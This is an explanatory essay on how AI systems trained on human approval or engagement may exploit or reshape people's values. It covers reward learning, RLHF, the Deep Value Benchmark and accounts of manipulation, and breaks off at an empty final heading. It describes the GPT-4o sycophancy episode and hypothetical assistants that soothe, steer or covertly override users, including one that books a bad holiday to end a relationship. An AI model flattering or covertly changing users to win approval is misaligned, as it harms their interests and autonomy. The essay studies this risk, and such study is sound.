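# Manipulation of human values by AI systems and the short-term interests behind it

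## How AI systems learn what people want

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products a person sees, and chatbots answer people's questions. Nobody can write down an exact rule for what makes a video worth watching or an answer good, so developers collect people's reactions and train the system to produce more of whatever drew a favourable one. Researchers call this reward learning. Developers infer a quantity, the reward, from human feedback or behaviour and then train the system to maximise it.

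Using people's reactions to learn what they want raises a worry about manipulation, roughly, influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. A person's favourable reaction in the moment may not match what they care about on reflection, and a system they use every day may change both their reactions and what they care about. The system could then get favourable reactions by changing the person instead of serving them.

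### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish two kinds of evidence about what someone wants. A stated preference is what a person says, rates or votes for when asked, and a thumbs-up counts as one. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from a person's choices, such as clicks or purchases. Revealed preference belongs to rational choice theory, which assumes that people act to satisfy their preferences as far as they can. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that, on this assumption, an observer can infer from choices both what a person prefers and how strongly, and express the result as a number. Economists call this number utility, and machine learning researchers usually call it reward.

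People make mistakes, so engineers assume they are more likely, but not certain, to choose better options. In this model, the probability of a choice rises with the exponential of its utility. The same formula applies to clicks and direct comparisons, so systems that look quite different use it.

Neither sort of evidence is the same as a value. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, distinguishes shallow preferences from values. Shallow preferences operate only in specific instances, while values are the guiding concerns that shape a person's judgements across many situations. Someone who values their health may still want fast food tonight. That is a short-term preference, the one they hold at the moment of choosing. Their reflective preference, the one they would endorse after informed and unhurried thought,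 may be different.

### Recommenders and engagement

Most recommenders learn from revealed preferences in the form of engagement, which is measured use of a product, such as clicks, time spent or return visits. X, formerly Twitter, released code for its feed in January 2026, and the trade outlet PPC Land described how the feed ranks posts. For each candidate post, the system predicts the probability that the user will react in each of 15 ways, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering, muting and blocking. It then combines the probabilities into one weighted score.

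A feed might score each post by multiplying the predicted chance of each reaction by a weight and adding the results. With invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a block, a post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.25. A more provocative post, with chances of 5%, 5% and 0.2% for the same reactions, scores 0.05 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.45. It ranks higher in the feed, although half as many people would like it and twice as many would block its author.

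According to research reviewed in *Compass* (2026), engagement-based feeds keep users longer than chronological ones. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) explains that this design assumes behaviour is a useful proxy for what users want, need or value. Asking users can give a different answer. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter's engagement-based ranking against a reverse-chronological feed and found that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected.

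### Reward, policy and horizon

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces its basic terms with the example of a thermostat that has to learn from scratch to keep a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat receives a number called the reward, which is 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that maps the situation to an action, such as "heater on below 70, off otherwise". Training adjusts the policy until it collects as much reward as possible.

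The horizon is the number of future steps that count towards the total reward. Suppose a room is at 65 degrees and the heater adds one degree per step. A myopic thermostat, which counts only the next step, gains nothing by switching the heater on, because neither 65 nor 66 degrees earns a reward. With a horizon of three steps, it also counts the reward for reaching 68 degrees, so switching the heater on increases its total. Designers can also apply a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

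Some recommenders are myopic because they rank each post only by the predicted reactions to that post. Others are built with reinforcement learning and maximise total engagement over many steps.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Chatbot developers rely more on stated preferences. Their best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains one model to predict human ratings, then trains another to produce outputs that the first scores highly. Lambert traces the standard procedure to InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2022.

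Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text from the web. Given a question, such a model may continue the text without answering. Developers then train it on example answers until it responds like an assistant. The original method used about ten thousand examples, most of them written by people.

Next, a rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. In an example from Lambert, someone is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A blunt answer tells them to practise and stop overthinking, while a warmer one acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run before resting. The rater might pick the warmer answer. Developers gather many such choices (InstructGPT's set covered 33,000 prompts) and train a reward model on them. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model, altered to output a single score for any answer to a given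 prompt.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the results of paired comparisons. If answers *i* and *j* have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability that a rater prefers *i* is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

If the warm answer scores 2 and the blunt one scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that raters will choose the warm answer about 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters.

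Training adjusts the model's scores to lower the average penalty for bad predictions. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, so in this example it is 0.31 if the rater picked the warm answer and 1.31 if the rater picked the blunt one. If raters chose the warm answer nine times in ten, the gap between the two scores would settle near 2.2.

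A score summarises how often people choose an answer over others, but the formula doesn't include their reasons. A correct answer and a flattering one get equal scores if people choose them equally often over the same alternative.

In the last stage the chatbot writes answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Written out, training looks for the policy π that maximises

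$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, averaged over the answers that the policy produces. The second term is a penalty that grows as the chatbot's behaviour moves away from that of the model it started as, and β sets its strength. Developers include it because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a chatbot that optimises the stand-in too hard drifts towards answers that score well without being good.

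In training, a chatbot's prompts usually come from a fixed dataset, and its answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Training therefore rewards each answer by itself, without accounting for where a conversation might lead. Developers can train over whole conversations, but Lambert presents single-answer training as the common case.

### Thumbs, hearts and written principles

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and they supplement paid raters' judgments with users' reactions and written principles. Human feedback is still central, as Sharma and colleagues note.

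Developers can also use users' reactions as a source of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training in which several reward signals rate each response for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written guidelines and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. However, it withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

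Besides thumbs-up ratings from users and judgments from paid raters, who typically aren't part of the conversation, some developers also use engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with user engagement as the declared goal. Engagement is measured across many users and no training algorithm can optimise it directly, so the team built substitutes. The main one was a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to trained annotators' rankings of which reply was more engaging. Other models predicted what a user would do next. The team kept two of these to select training examples, one predicting whether the user would continue chatting within ten minutes and the other whether the user would give a thumbs-up. They found user signals too noisy to serve as the main reward.

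*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply, partly because hearts correlate with users coming back. A heart is a stated preference, but choosing it partly because it predicts use blurs the distinction between recommenders that learn from behaviour and chatbots that learn from ratings.

AI systems can also learn from written principles. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes starting with the principles in a document called the Model Spec, then using thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals to teach models how to apply them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a new constitution for its models in January 2026 and uses it at several stages of training. Claude generates training material from the document, including sample conversations and rankings of possible responses. Such a ranking can serve the same purpose as a rater's comparison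 of two answers, but it is based on the company's text instead of one person's reaction.

### The assumption of fixed preferences

A thermostat that learns from rewards can change the temperature of a room, but not which temperatures are rewarded. When the reward comes from a person, the system may also be able to change what gets rewarded, because its actions affect the person giving the reward.

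Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing techniques represent human preferences with a single static reward function. This assumes that preferences do not change over time and that the system does not influence them. The first assumption can fail even when the second holds, since people's tastes change as they age regardless of what the system does.

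The assumption that preferences are fixed takes a different form in each method. A recommender typically counts each click as reward when it happens, so after six months, the clicks may reflect tastes that its recommendations have shaped. With RLHF, developers usually fit the reward model to comparisons that people have already made, then keep it unchanged while they train the chatbot. Tan and colleagues add that matching a system to a reward function treats preferences as complete and as independent of context and other people.

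Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request of hers for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. A single fixed reward function cannot represent both Alices. In a second version the assistant has learned during training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well, so it soothes her, she goes on eating badly, and she ends up truly satisfied. (Their formal model replaces the single function with a family of them, one for each state that a person's mind can be in.)

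### The central argument

The worry about manipulation can now be put as an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. What people state can diverge from what they value on reflection.
2. AI systems can change what people state and what they value.
3. Training and business reward whatever raises approval or use now.
4. Therefore, a system trained on stated preferences can succeed by exploiting those preferences or by changing them, instead of serving the person.

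Each premise has defenders in the literature. Sharma and colleagues argue for a version of premise 1, writing that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences, so optimising against them may fail people's long-term interests. Carroll and colleagues base their whole analysis on premise 2. On the business half of premise 3, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, uses participants' reflections to suggest that engagement metrics persist because they suit platforms' incentives rather than because they reflect what users value.

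Exploiting people and changing them are separate routes to the conclusion. Exploitation requires only premises 1 and 3, because if people reliably rate flattery above candour, a system can earn high ratings without changing them. Changing people also requires premise 2, as with Alice's soothing assistant. The argument also applies to revealed preferences, such as the clicks that recommenders use in place of ratings.

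The argument does not require the system to intend anything. A policy that happens to please people by soothing them gets more reward than one that doesn't, and training strengthens it for that reason alone. The conclusion is also only that the effect can happen. Someone could accept all four lines and still think the effect is small in practice, because the gap in premise 1 is narrow for most requests, the influence in premise 2 is weak, or companies that annoy their customers in the long run lose them.

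## Three ways a stated preference can be shallow

Premise 1 of the argument is that the preferences people state can differ from what they value on reflection. Such preferences can be shallow for three different reasons. People may form a preference only when asked, so that it depends on how the question is worded. They may know exactly what they want but give too little weight to the future. Or they may judge well in familiar situations but badly in new ones. A request to convert a file or repair a spreadsheet formula has none of these problems, so the premise matters mostly where people's tastes, habits or convictions are involved.

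### Preferences constructed when asked

In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of gambles. One gamble in each pair offered a good chance of a modest prize, and the other a small chance of a large one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the safe gamble pays $10 with a 90% chance and the long shot pays $90 with a 10% chance, so that each is worth $9 on average. When people pick one to play, many take the safe gamble. But when they name the lowest price they would accept for each, many of the same people ask more for the long shot. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

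No single ranking fits both answers. Someone who chooses the safe gamble over the long shot, but asks $7 for the safe gamble and $8 for the long shot, has circular preferences. They prefer the safe gamble to the long shot, value the long shot the same as $8, prefer $8 to $7, and value $7 the same as the safe gamble.

A common explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the prize money, while a choice draws attention to the odds of winning. On this account, people form a preference from whatever the question makes prominent, rather than reporting one they already hold. The pattern persisted when experimenters paid people according to their answers, which counts against economists' suspicion that participants had too little at stake to think carefully.

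Reward learning has this problem too, because developers have to choose which question to ask raters. Suppose raters would pick answer A over answer B side by side, but would give B more stars if they saw each answer alone. Then no single set of Bradley-Terry scores fits both results, and the chatbot's behaviour depends partly on whether the rating form shows the answers together or separately.

Asking people to explain their choices may not help much. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed participants two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants missed most of the swaps and explained choices they had never made. Some mentioned a detail, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The team named the effect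 choice blindness.

The participants may have had no real preference between the faces, or they may have had a weak preference between two strangers and not bothered to remember it. The team later used altered questionnaires on moral and political issues, and many participants argued for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes before. Trivial stakes are therefore less likely to explain all the results, although some participants may not have paid attention to the form. Even if the participants did have a weak preference, people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. A developer who adds a box asking why a user clicked thumbs-up may collect such reasons.

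Constructed preferences need not be arbitrary. Tan and colleagues also hold that people construct their preferences, but say they do so from reasons and values. Someone comparing two flats may have no ranking until they have thought about the rent, the light and the distance from their mother's house, though they already cared about all three. Their preference is shallow only if they formed it without considering something that matters to them, as they might if they had only ten seconds and a photograph. Some preferences need no constructing, so a lifelong vegetarian whose meal is swapped for steak will notice.

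### Preferences that shortchange tomorrow

A preference can be settled, and the same every night, and still be short-sighted. Economists often describe this with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a model in which people apply one extra cut to everything that isn't happening now:

$$U = u_0 + \beta\left(\delta u_1 + \delta^2 u_2 + \dots\right)$$

Here $u_0$ is how good today is, $u_1$ is how good tomorrow is, and so on. The number δ represents ordinary patience, reducing the weight of each outcome a little more for every day of delay. The number β, unrelated to the β in the formula for training chatbots, is the extra cut. To isolate its effect, we can set δ to 1 and β to 0.6.

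Suppose an evening online brings a person 5 units of pleasure that night and 8 units of harm the next day, and they weight anything in the future at 0.6. If they decide that night, the evening scores 5 − 0.6 × 8 = 0.2, so they stay online. If they decide the day before, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so the evening scores 0.6 × (5 − 8) = −1.8 and they plan to switch off. Their choice changes even though the evening is the same and they have learned nothing new about it.

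This conflict comes from the special weight on the present, not from impatience alone. If every day of delay instead multiplied an outcome by 0.6, the evening would again score 0.2 tonight. The day before, it would score 0.6 × 5 − 0.36 × 8 = 0.12, which is still a yes. Someone who discounts this way cares little about tomorrow, but their plans and actions agree. With the special weight on the present, anyone in this example whose β is below 0.625 (5 divided by 8) stays online against their own plan.

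A platform sees the evening's clicks and usually has no record of the plan. If it infers what people want from what they do, it concludes that the evening was worth having, even though the pleasure and the cost, counted equally, come to −3. A thousand such evenings would make it more confident of the same wrong conclusion. (Some economic models of engagement start from users who are inconsistent in this way.)

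The model shows that the person disagrees with themselves, but not which choice is right. If they set a screen-time limit on Monday and override it on Tuesday, an observer could call either choice their revealed preference. One point in favor of Monday's choice is that the extra cut then applies equally to the pleasure and the later harm, so it can't change which one outweighs the other. Someone could still favor Tuesday's choice by arguing that Monday's planner won't be there to enjoy anything.

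The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about which desires to have. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes that this desire did not move them, while a willing addict is content to want it. The two may behave identically, so clicks and purchases can't distinguish them.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses Frankfurt's distinction to define deep values as things people want to want when they reflect, such as loyalty or justice. Shallow preferences are things people simply want, such as one accent over another. The researchers add that people can disagree about colours without anyone being at fault, whereas people who disagree about justice tend to think somebody is wrong. Deep values are also likely to be more central to a person's identity.

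It can be hard to tell which kind of desire someone is acting on. Chappell's essay *An immediate danger from AI* discusses students who have a chatbot do their coursework. They may value learning but give in to temptation, like the unwilling addict, or they may not care much about learning and prefer the credential and the free time. Chappell, a professor, is unsure how to tell these possibilities apart, since a student's mind has no separate record of true values to check. He suggests that students who are giving in to temptation might feel guilty, agree on reflection that a real education would be better for them, or accept rules that put the temptation out of reach.

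He also raises an explanation that doesn't involve shallowness. Students may value education but judge that they can't risk their economic prospects on it while their classmates appear to be cheating. In that case, their choice reflects competition with their classmates, and a reform that stopped everyone from cheating might suit them well.

Premise 1 is true of the tempted students but not of those who don't care about learning, because a chatbot that writes their essays gives them what they value. Chappell finds their case distressing for a different reason. He thinks it is good for people to get what they want and also good for them to develop, and he had hoped the two would coincide. His proposed tests are useful but imperfect, because most of them consist of asking students what they value, and a student whose professor asks whether they value learning has an obvious reason to say yes.

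### Values in unfamiliar conditions

The evidence that values become unreliable in new conditions is much thinner. It is mainly an analogy that AI safety researchers have drawn between people and machine-learning models. A model that classifies ordinary photographs well can fail on pictures unlike its training data, a problem known as distributional shift. It can also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make the model give a wrong answer. People also formed their values in a limited range of circumstances, so their judgements may make sense within that range and become close to random outside it.

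On this view, an AI system could corrupt someone's values while trying to help. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. It might offer new pleasures that are irresistible to some part of human motivation, such as stronger versions of today's games and social media. It might also produce persuasive but wrong moral arguments because someone asked for them.

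Even trying to find out what someone likes most carries a risk. If a thousand options are all equally good for a person, but their reactions contain random errors, the option that gets the best reaction will be the one with the largest error in its favour. A system that searches through more options will find larger errors. Although nobody designed it to do so, it then resembles an attacker looking for adversarial examples.

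A natural objection is that people, unlike image classifiers, can stop, notice that a situation is strange and reason about it. Explicit reasoning has worked in cities and laboratories that look nothing like the environment in which humans evolved, while image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to their training data. On this view, only quick, intuitive judgements are in danger.

Defenders of the analogy reply that reasoning has adversarial examples too, namely convincing but false arguments. They agree that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that the confusion people feel when the two conflict is a useful warning. But the check fails when both are wrong in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, or when one is so confident that it overrides the other. Cults and conspiracy theories suggest that human persuaders sometimes get past the check. No experiment has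 settled whether it would hold against a system that searches much harder for ways past it.

A reflective preference can also be a worse guide than a gut reaction. If someone reasons their way to a theory on which killing a class of people would bring about a golden age, and all they have against it is a gut feeling that this is wrong, the gut feeling is right.

A deeper objection is that it is unclear how a value could be mistaken at all. An image classifier that labels a cat as a dog is wrong because the animal is in fact a cat. But if someone's values are the standard for what is good for them, there seems to be no further fact for those values to get wrong. The objector adds that a person faced with two utterly alien outcomes would probably be indifferent between them rather than rank them at random. If an argument then persuaded them to favour one, it would have changed their beliefs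 about the outcomes without changing their values.

Part of the reply is to accept this last point. Values may apply to people's mental models of the world rather than to the world itself, so in a very unfamiliar situation the model fails first and the value has no sound model to apply to. The rest of the reply is that some values seem less arbitrary than others. A value that someone has held since childhood, or can defend at length, is more plausibly theirs than one caused by a cosmic ray striking their brain. A judgement about a situation far from anything the person knows seems more like the value caused by the cosmic ray.

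Someone who rejects that intuition can still accept a weaker version of the worry. People sometimes look back on a period of their lives, such as two years lost to a game, and conclude that they were acting against what they cared about. By their own later standards they made a mistake, and they recognised it too late to prevent it.

### What models learn from people's choices

Even if people do have deeper values, a system that learns from their choices has to infer those values. Ashkinaze and colleagues give the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, even when this means a longer wait. By coincidence, all these doctors practise family medicine. An assistant could conclude that the patient wants clear explanations, or that the patient wants family doctors. Both conclusions fit every past choice, and they lead to different recommendations only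 when the patient needs a specialist.

The Deep Value Benchmark tests what a language model infers about a user when deep values coincide with surface features. It takes eleven values from two established lists, one of moral duties and one of basic human values, and pairs them with features such as formal or informal language. The model first reads 5, 20 or 40 examples in which the user always picks the same combination, such as avoiding harm in formal language over justice in informal language. The test question then swaps the features, and the model has to predict whether the user would choose avoiding harm in informal language or justice in formal language.

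The score is the share of test questions on which the model follows the value rather than the surface feature. Guessing would give 0.5. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta gave about 105,000 usable answers. Their average score was 0.30, and all nine scored below chance.

More examples made almost no difference. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones from the same family. In follow-up tests, asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because they focused on the surface features in their written reasoning. Telling them outright to follow the deeper value raised it only to 0.33. Results varied more by value. Models followed tradition about half the time (0.51) and universalism less often (0.42).

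In the examples, the value and the surface feature predict the user's choices equally well, so the data support either guess and a score of 0.30 is less bad than it sounds. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this a worst case and acknowledge that predicting the value isn't always reasonable. The test measures a model's default when the evidence is balanced, and the models defaulted to the surface feature. The score of 0.33 is more worrying because the models had been told to follow the deeper value, which removes the ambiguity. They did much better when the researchers told them which values were at stake, so they seem to have trouble inferring a value from a pattern of choices. All nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

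The researchers also tested people, and the results give some support to the distinction between deep values and shallow preferences. Crowdworkers rated each item on a scale from deep value to shallow preference, and their ratings agreed with the researchers' labels about 70% of the time. Agreement was 90% for the surface features used in the benchmark, but the researchers had chosen those features partly because they were rated shallow. In another study, participants were told in advance which value a user favoured, and in 91% of trials they expected the user to pick the matching option. Because they already knew the value, this result does not measure how well people would do on the models' task.

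### The case against treating preferences as values

Tan and colleagues give reasons to doubt that these results are due to immature reward-learning models and that better ones would recover people's values from enough choices. The standard model of choice treats human error as random noise, which averages out over many observations. But much human error is systematic, and more data does not remove an error that points the same way each time. For example, people respond to how a question frames the options, feel losses more strongly than gains, and misjudge very high and very low probabilities.

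An engineer could try to correct for biases, but only those psychologists have discovered so far. A system could instead try to learn the biases along with the preferences, but Tan and colleagues point to a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that different combinations of goals and mistakes can explain the same behaviour, and that a rule favouring simpler explanations doesn't identify the right one.

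The full exponential formula for choices uses $e^{kU}$, where *U* is utility and *k* measures how reliably the person picks better options. Only the product *kU* affects the prediction, so reversing the signs of both *k* and *U* changes nothing. If a man orders fast food every night, the formula fits equally well whether he loves it and chooses well or hates it and reliably chooses what he likes least. Everyone rejects the second explanation because of what people already assume about each other, since his orders alone can't rule it out.

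A system therefore has to make some assumption of this kind, and Tan and colleagues favour resource rationality, which treats people as making sensible use of limited time and attention. On this view, many biases are side effects of saving mental effort, which narrows down the mistakes a system should expect. For example, someone who picks the first acceptable restaurant on a list is probably saving effort, so a system should not infer that they love that restaurant.

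Even if nobody made mistakes, a utility function could still misrepresent what people prefer. It gives every option a number, so for any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equal. Suppose someone is torn between a job abroad and staying near an ailing parent. If the two options were exactly equal, an extra $100 in salary would be enough to make them choose the job. It isn't, which suggests that the person has no common scale for weighing the options. Tan and colleagues discuss alternatives, such as giving each option a range of values or several separate scores instead of one number.

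They also argue that a bare preference leaves out the concepts people use when they decide. One rater may choose a chatbot's reply because it is honest and another because it is kind. Both record the same preference, but they will disagree when honesty and kindness conflict. A system that learned the raters' concepts might predict this disagreement, but one that learned only their choices would not detect it until they chose differently.

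Preferences are still useful. Tan and colleagues say the assumption that people maximise preferences has been enormously successful in economics, and they accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Someone choosing among cheap flights, for example, is probably content to put a price on an extra hour of travel. Their objection is stronger for a general assistant that handles a person's work, health and friendships together.

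### People as conflicting parts

Someone could accept all of this evidence and use it to argue against premise 1. If people make up their preferences when asked, then they also make up what they say after a week of reflection, with more time and different prompts. No answer would then be more real than one given under other conditions, so there would be no deeper values for stated preferences to differ from.

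*The self-unalignment problem*, an essay based mostly on the ideas of the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, suggests a way to keep the premise without assuming one hidden set of values. Kulveit describes a person as a collection of parts that share a picture of the world but have different goals. Some process of aggregation, a little like a vote, turns those goals into action. "What the person wants" could then mean what the process produces, what the separate parts want, or what a better process would produce from the same parts.

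An AI system that aims at the wrong one of these can go badly wrong. In one of the essay's examples, someone asks an assistant to make them more productive at work. Friends, family, sport and art also compete for their attention, so the assistant could succeed by making them care less about those things. It would then satisfy the request, which the process produced, at the expense of the parts that did not influence it.

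Acting on what a person seems to want deep down, rather than what they asked for, can also be dangerous. In another example, someone asks for help choosing a holiday with their partner. The assistant simulates years of their inner deliberation, concludes that they stay in the relationship out of fear and really want to leave, and books somewhere horrible to cause a break-up. Any theory that ranks deep values above stated ones has to explain why that booking is wrong, and this question leads to the old dispute about paternalism.

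On Kulveit's picture, premise 1 requires only that a person can have conflicting wants. Alice's order for fast food and her earlier instruction to refuse it both come from her, and each leaves out something the other expresses. A system that follows the order and ignores the instruction misses part of what she wants, even if there is no fact about which one reflects the real Alice. The objection therefore defeats a strong version of the premise, in which reflection uncovers a fixed set of values. It does not defeat a weaker version, in which what someone says at one moment can neglect other things they care about.

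Under the weaker version, it no longer follows that the reflective answer is the better one. Frankfurt's second-order desires don't automatically make it better, since people can have conflicting wishes about what to want. Kulveit suspects that a person's desires, and their desires about those desires, could settle into many different stable arrangements. Giving every part of a person more time to think might also favour some goals just because they are easier to work out.

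A capable system that learns from approval might come to represent the parts and the process that combines them, since that would help it predict what the person will approve of. It could then raise its score by strengthening whichever part is easiest to satisfy.

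## When influence on values is manipulation

Premise 2 of the argument is that AI systems can change what people state and what they value. Such changes are not always bad. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that uses reinforcement learning to choose the order of a student's maths exercises. To be useful, the program has to change what students believe about maths. It would be too broad to treat all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulation, as some researchers have proposed, because that definition would not distinguish teaching from deception.

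Most philosophers who write about manipulation ask what makes an act of influence wrong. The researcher Nora Ammann instead examines how a person's values changed, so her approach also covers slow changes that no single act caused.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

Suppose a man is about to cancel his gym membership and the manager wants to keep him. If she shows him that his blood pressure has fallen since he joined, she is using rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can evaluate. If she threatens to call in a large debt he owes her unless he stays, she is using coercion, which leaves someone only one acceptable option. If she tells him that the rival gym is closing when she knows it isn't, she is using deception, which tries to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false. If she renews his membership automatically unless he objects, she is using a nudge, which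 changes how a choice is set up but leaves all the options open.

She could also send the trainer he has a crush on to ask him whether he is giving up on her. Most people would call this manipulation, even though nobody has lied to him and he can still leave.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, note that persuasion and coercion are open, so the target usually knows someone is trying to influence them. Coercion also leaves a person's reasoning intact. If the man stays because he can't pay the debt, he has understood his situation correctly. The trainer's question, by contrast, works by interfering with how he decides.

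Researchers generally treat deception as one kind of manipulation. They disagree more about the word "persuasion". Susser and colleagues reserve it for rational persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses it for any influence aimed at changing beliefs or behaviour, so that manipulation is a type of persuasion. An experiment that finds a chatbot persuaded people may therefore not show whether it gave them good reasons.

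Nudges are harder to classify. To judge whether a nudge is manipulative, Susser and colleagues ask whether it is hidden, and whether it exploits a weakness in people's decision-making or corrects for one. A nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it is in plain view and helps people think. Putting salad at eye level and cake near the floor in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it relies on a habit of attention that diners don't notice. Susser and colleagues add that a manipulative nudge can still be justified if it does enough good.

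### Three accounts of what manipulation is

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. The influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting their choice. The vulnerability may be one that most people share, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or a personal one, such as loneliness or debt.

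Susser and colleagues focus on secrecy because people can allow for influences they know about. A shopper who knows that a salesman works on commission can discount his enthusiasm. If she doesn't know, the commission can affect her decision without her taking it into account, and she may later feel manipulated. Susser and colleagues conclude that manipulation threatens autonomy, a person's capacity to make their own choices. Klenk and Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. They think anyone who claims that manipulative technology reduces autonomy needs evidence, since the claim doesn't follow from the definition of manipulation.

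According to Akbulut and colleagues, the philosopher Robert Noggle holds that manipulation induces a "faulty mental state" in its target, which may be a false belief or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. In *Othello*, Iago stokes Othello's jealousy until Othello is certain of an affair that never happened. Pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets also work by stirring emotion, and they give most smokers no new information. Noggle's account explains why they still don't seem clearly manipulative, since the fear they cause is appropriate to the risk.

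This account needs a standard for what counts as faulty. Noggle has proposed using the influencer's own standard, so that manipulators try to make others think or feel in ways the manipulators themselves consider mistaken. A sincere preacher of a false doctrine would therefore not count as a manipulator. But this standard is difficult to apply to software, which may have no view about which fears are reasonable.

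Carroll and colleagues describe four features that definitions of manipulation draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They call these features axes because a case can have more or less of each, and they don't settle on one definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues explain this with a diagram in which arrows run from the system's action to the things it affects, and from those to its reward. If a route from action to reward passes through the user's preferences, the system has an incentive to change them. It may never act on this incentive, for example because its training was too short or its data too limited.

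Carroll and colleagues use intent to pick out systems that reliably act on their incentives. A system has intent in this sense if an observer can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and that designers remain responsible for what they build. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. They also discuss a definition of harm on which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it.

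Each axis is hard to use in a definition of manipulation. Incentives are not strictly necessary, since a system with random settings could manipulate someone by luck. Leaving out intent makes a definition too broad, because it would cover a harmful message that a system tried once while exploring at random. Including intent requires measuring it, and researchers disagree about how to do that. Harm depends on contested values. If a news feed moves a reader's politics to the left, people will disagree about whether it harmed her and about what she would have believed without it.

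*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) recommends a definition under which influence is covert if people are unaware of at least one of three things: that an attempt to influence them is taking place, how it works, or how it affects their decisions, values and beliefs. Most users of a video app know that it recommends videos to keep them watching, but far fewer could explain how it chooses them or say how a year of its recommendations has affected their interests.

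### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues separate two ways in which manipulation can hurt people. Process harm comes from the attempt itself, because trying to get around someone's reasoning fails to respect it, even if the attempt doesn't work. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does, and the change is bad for them. If the gym manager sends the attractive trainer, there is process harm but no outcome harm, whether the man cancels anyway or stays and becomes healthier.

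European law is narrower and bans manipulative AI mainly where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues argue that testers need to look at the process too. Before a company releases a model, testers can observe what it writes but not what will happen to its users. Manipulative messages would also be a useful warning sign if they reliably changed people's minds, but in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, the number of such messages did not consistently predict how many people changed their minds.

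Outcome harm is especially hard to judge when a person's values have changed, because he will judge the change by his new values and may well be pleased with it. A man who buys a bad used car, by contrast, can compare it with what he wanted.

### Four cases

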